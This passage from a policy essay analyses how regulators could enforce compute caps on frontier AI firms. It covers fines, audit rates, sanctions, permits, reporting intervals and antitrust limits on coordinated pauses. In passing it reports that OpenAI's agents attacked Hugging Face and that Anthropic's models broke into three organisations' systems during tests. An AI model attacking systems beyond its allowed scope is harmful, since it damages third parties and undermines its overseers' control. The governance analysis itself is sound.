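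In the earlier example, a breach was worth $500 million to the firm and the verifier audited a quarter of reports. The fine needed to keep reports truthful was $2.5 billion if an audit exposed 80% of breaches, and $10 billion if it exposed 20%. The EU's maximum fine is 48% of the smaller figure and 12% of the larger.

A $1.2 billion fine would deter a breach worth about $500 million only if the firm faced at least a 42% chance of paying it. The verifier could achieve this by auditing about 52% of reports if audits exposed 80% of breaches. If audits exposed only 20%, auditing every report would not be enough. At the original audit rate of 25%, the fine would deter breaches worth up to $240 million if audits exposed 80% of breaches, and up to $60 million if they exposed 20%.

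This comparison makes present law look stronger than it is, because it assumes that the Commission imposes the maximum fine. The AI Act also contains no compute cap, so a firm could be fined for failing to notify the Commission or for misleading it, but not for using too much compute.

American penalties are much smaller. California's SB 53 allows the state's attorney general to seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Neither law requires regular compute reports. If they did, and a court counted 26 false reports in a year as separate violations, the maximum penalties would total $26 million in California and $76 million in New York. A firm that expected to gain $500 million from the breach could pay either penalty and still expect to profit.

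*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft federal bill with penalties of up to $1 million per day. At that maximum, a firm would have to be in violation for 500 days before the penalties equalled its $500 million gain, and for almost seven years before they reached $2.5 billion. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, would move the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Lau and colleagues say that its Democratic co-sponsor is now reworking it to override only state laws that are less strict.

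Any federal penalty needs the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats will have 56 senators and about 259 representatives, so an override would also need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

### Sanctions that stop the work

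The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). If the hypothetical firm earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU, losing that market for six months would cost it $4 billion in revenue, though less in profit. But the firm could still use the model internally to develop its successor, and a cap on research is meant to slow that development.

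Suspending or reducing the firm's research would address the breach more directly. If a firm spent six months at 20% under a 15% cap, the regulator could limit it to 10% for the next six months, which would bring its average for the year back to 15%. The penalty should probably be larger, because results obtained early can speed up later research.

While officials are still investigating, they could order the firm to use all its compute to serve customers. The AI Futures Project proposed this as a stopgap to pause frontier development across the industry. If applied to one firm, the order would let it keep earning revenue, so officials might be willing to act on weaker evidence than a shutdown would require. The group warns that firms could prepare for such an order by generating training data in advance, and that their staff could continue to make models more efficient.

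Anthropic's recent pause suggests that a firm can survive a suspension of large runs. The company postponed the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller internal research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that it would make up for some of the delay. A firm suspended only from large runs could make up time in the same way.

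Cutting off a firm's chip supply would work more slowly, since the firm could still use the chips it has. But if its compute would otherwise have quadrupled in a year, six months without new chips would leave it with half the compute it expected to have by then. The US government already threatens foreign data centres with this sanction. Under the November rule on remote access, existing providers that serve Chinese companies must obtain licences within 90 days or face future export restrictions. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. Using the same sanction against an American developer that buys chips for use in the United States would probably require a new law.

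Personal liability would punish the people who decide whether to cheat. American law already does this for company accounts. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, an executive who wilfully certifies a false financial report can go to prison for up to 20 years. A similar rule could require a named executive to sign each compute report. The firm couldn't take on a prison sentence for her, and the threat wouldn't depend on the firm's turnover. But prosecutors would have to prove that she knew the report was false, which gives executives a reason not to ask how their staff classify experiments. Requiring her to certify that she had checked the method as well as the result could reduce this problem.

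### Enforcement so far

The Commission issued its first formal information requests under the AI Act on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned the safety and security of advanced models, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

By 24 November, the EU was still gathering information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about the year's safety incidents, and mentions no fine or market restriction. The newsletter also summarises an open letter urging the EU to follow up with evaluations, market removal and fines. The signatories want the EU to be able to check providers' claims, including those about how much compute they use.

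The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers on 30 September. *Incumbent Advantage*, from the opinion newsletter AI Central, says the agency plans to compel testimony from METR and from executives at OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation concerns disclosure and the containment of AI agents, not compute.

The White House accord now has deadlines but still has no penalties. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes the White House, says the signatories agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They also promised to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January.

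The US government has shown that it can act quickly. In June, it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Members of both parties questioned the legal basis, a legal technology firm sued, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls before the end of the month. A regulator with clear statutory powers might have faced less opposition, but cutting off a widely used model would still hurt customers and give them a reason to lobby for its return.

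A suspected chip-smuggling case took much longer. Lau and colleagues relay a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, before the department passed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025. About a year later, on 23 November 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed on its list of restricted buyers, after press coverage turned the case into a political scandal. Lawmakers criticised the delay, while a spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

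None of these cases involved a compute limit, but they suggest that officials are more likely to act on a dramatic incident than on a discrepancy in a firm's records. A compute breach would usually look like a discrepancy.

### A breach that ends before the audit

A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about a month on 10,000 H100s, but could take about three days on 100,000. If firms report every two weeks, the faster run could be over before the firm files a report that covers it. The slower run would appear in a report while still under way, if the firm reported it truthfully or the auditor checked quickly enough.

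The FRONTIER Act would require licensed verifiers to report at least every six months. Six runs of one month each could fit between two reports. If a forbidden run is equally likely to end at any point in the cycle, the average wait for the next report would be three months under a six-month cycle, compared with one week under a two-week cycle. Under Illinois's yearly audits, the average wait would be six months.

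More frequent reports would therefore save a lot of time, but officials could easily lose it again by acting slowly. Four months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the Commission was still asking questions, according to Uuk. A firm could complete four one-month runs in that time. In an agreement between states, detecting a breach and deciding how to respond must also fit within what Gan calls the response window, the time the leader has before a cheating rival catches up.

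Delay does not greatly weaken a fine as a financial deterrent. At a discount rate of 10%, a regulator that collects its fine two years late can compensate by raising it from $2.5 billion to about $3 billion. The more serious problem is that the firm still has what it gained from the breach. A regulator can order the firm to delete a model, as the FTC did in 2021 with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had trained face-recognition models on its users' photos. But the regulator can't make researchers forget which method worked, and by then the firm may have used the model to write code or generate training data for another model.

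The AI Futures Project argues that risk assessments must look ahead, because checks after the event are useless when a single failure is unacceptable and irreversible. This applies most strongly to a compute cap meant to prevent one dangerous model. A cap meant to slow research can still work with some late enforcement, because a regulator can deduct the excess compute from the firm's future allowance.

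### Permission before a run

A regulator could instead require firms to get permission before starting a large training run. Four of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include approval by an authority before training. Prior approval would let the regulator refuse a dangerous run before the firm gained anything from it. The regulator would also have less to prove afterwards, because training without a permit would be an offence whether or not the model turned out to be dangerous.

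If officials do nothing under a system of fines, the firm keeps what it gained from the breach, but under a permit system it can't start the run until they approve it. The firm will therefore press for approval, and officials may find it easiest to approve every application. They would also depend on the firm's description of a model that did not yet exist.

If approval took 30 days and 10,000 chips sat idle throughout, the firm would lose about 7.2 million chip-hours, worth $14 million to $22 million at the $2 to $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier. It could reduce this loss by using the chips to serve customers. Releasing a model a month late could cost it much more, especially if competitors abroad did not have to wait.

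Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar objection when the White House began to claim a say over model releases. In *AI #167*, he argued that an approval process modelled on the FDA's would strangle American AI development unless China acted in parallel. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes instead that limits on compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American progress.

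A permit rule also needs a good trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that rules tied to a model's training compute may quickly become outdated, because capabilities increasingly depend on the software around a model and the compute used to run it. They would instead regulate large developers as companies. This approach might suit a cap on the share of compute better than permits for single runs would, since a regulator can't approve thousands of small experiments one by one but could approve a firm's research budget for the next quarter.

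Most current American proposals would intervene later than a permit rule would. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced in July, would establish testing before deployment, which would not stop a firm from completing a forbidden run and using the model internally. Amodei's principles come closer to a permit rule, because companies would have to assess risks before each new training run. Even a permit rule can't stop a firm from training secretly, so regulators would still need to find undeclared compute.

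### Why competitors may be unable to enforce a limit

A rival developer may have a stronger reason than any official to respond quickly, but its main way to do so is to abandon its own restraint. According to Help Net Security, the EU's formal complaint channel for breaches of model providers' main duties is open only to companies that build products on the model. A rival that doesn't use the model therefore can't file a complaint there.

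American antitrust law also makes it risky for competitors to agree on a limit. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to restrict output, as illegal "per se", without considering the justification. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks a court might put a formal pause in this category, because developers would be promising one another not to develop or release products.

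Even under the rule of reason, a safety argument might fail. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

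The legal risk depends on how the firms organise their restraint. A firm that slows down on its own makes no agreement, so it faces little risk, but it also has no promise from its rivals. Felstead considers separate contracts between each firm and a common auditor more defensible than a single agreement among all the firms. But a court might still see coordination if a finding against one firm required the others to stop as well. Commitments, verification and penalties for defection make a pause more likely to last, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

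Exchanging compute data could also raise antitrust problems. In 2014, the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to violate antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that this statement doesn't necessarily cover discussions of training investment, release dates or the pace of development. A compute report would show competitors how much a firm was investing in its next model and how much capacity it had for customers. Sending the details to a regulator or auditor would be safer, but the firms would then have to trust that body's verdict on one another.

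Existing antitrust safe harbours provide only partial protection, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. The main one, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, applies the rule of reason to joint research ventures and can limit damages to actual losses. But a promise by each firm to do less research of its own is not obviously a joint venture. Holland & Knight says a court would probably view more favourably an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each firm set its own timetable, but such an agreement wouldn't limit anyone's compute.

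The Justice Department can also review a proposed collaboration in advance and say whether it intends to sue. Its answer would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. The government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suspects that they want to protect themselves from competition. A narrower proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Lawmakers have added it to the annual defence bill,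 according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report. As described there, the proposal would not cover an agreement on compute.

Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop at specified thresholds. Firms that obeyed it would not be conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. A statutory compute cap would have the same advantage. Congress could also let an agency publish enough of each firm's results for rivals to check its compliance.

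### Whether customers and investors would act sooner

Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid a scandal in November. That is far more than any fine under present AI law, and no regulator had to make a decision. But investors were reacting to the loss of a leader, and the board reinstated him 11 days after he resigned. The episode is therefore weak support for the view, held by some people, that markets will punish firms faster than regulators can.

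Recruits may also reward responsible companies. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Mowshowitz likes this but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they want the job. Amodei also has an interest in believing that his company's reputation influences its rivals.

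Anthropic's share sale is evidence against relying on investors to punish a breach. On 30 July, the company disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests. On 19 November, it listed on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion in what UA.News calls the largest share sale in history. The disclosure did not keep investors from buying, perhaps because they gave the company credit for disclosing the incidents or thought the incidents mattered little to its profits.

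Shareholders might welcome a hidden breach of a compute limit, because the extra research could produce a better model sooner. They would have more reason to object if the firm put a false compute figure in a securities filing, since investors can sue over misleading statements that cost them money. But to win damages, they would need the share price to fall when the truth came out, and it might hardly move if investors expected only a $1 million penalty. It would probably fall much further if they expected a regulator to suspend the firm's training, so markets are more likely to strengthen official enforcement than to replace it.
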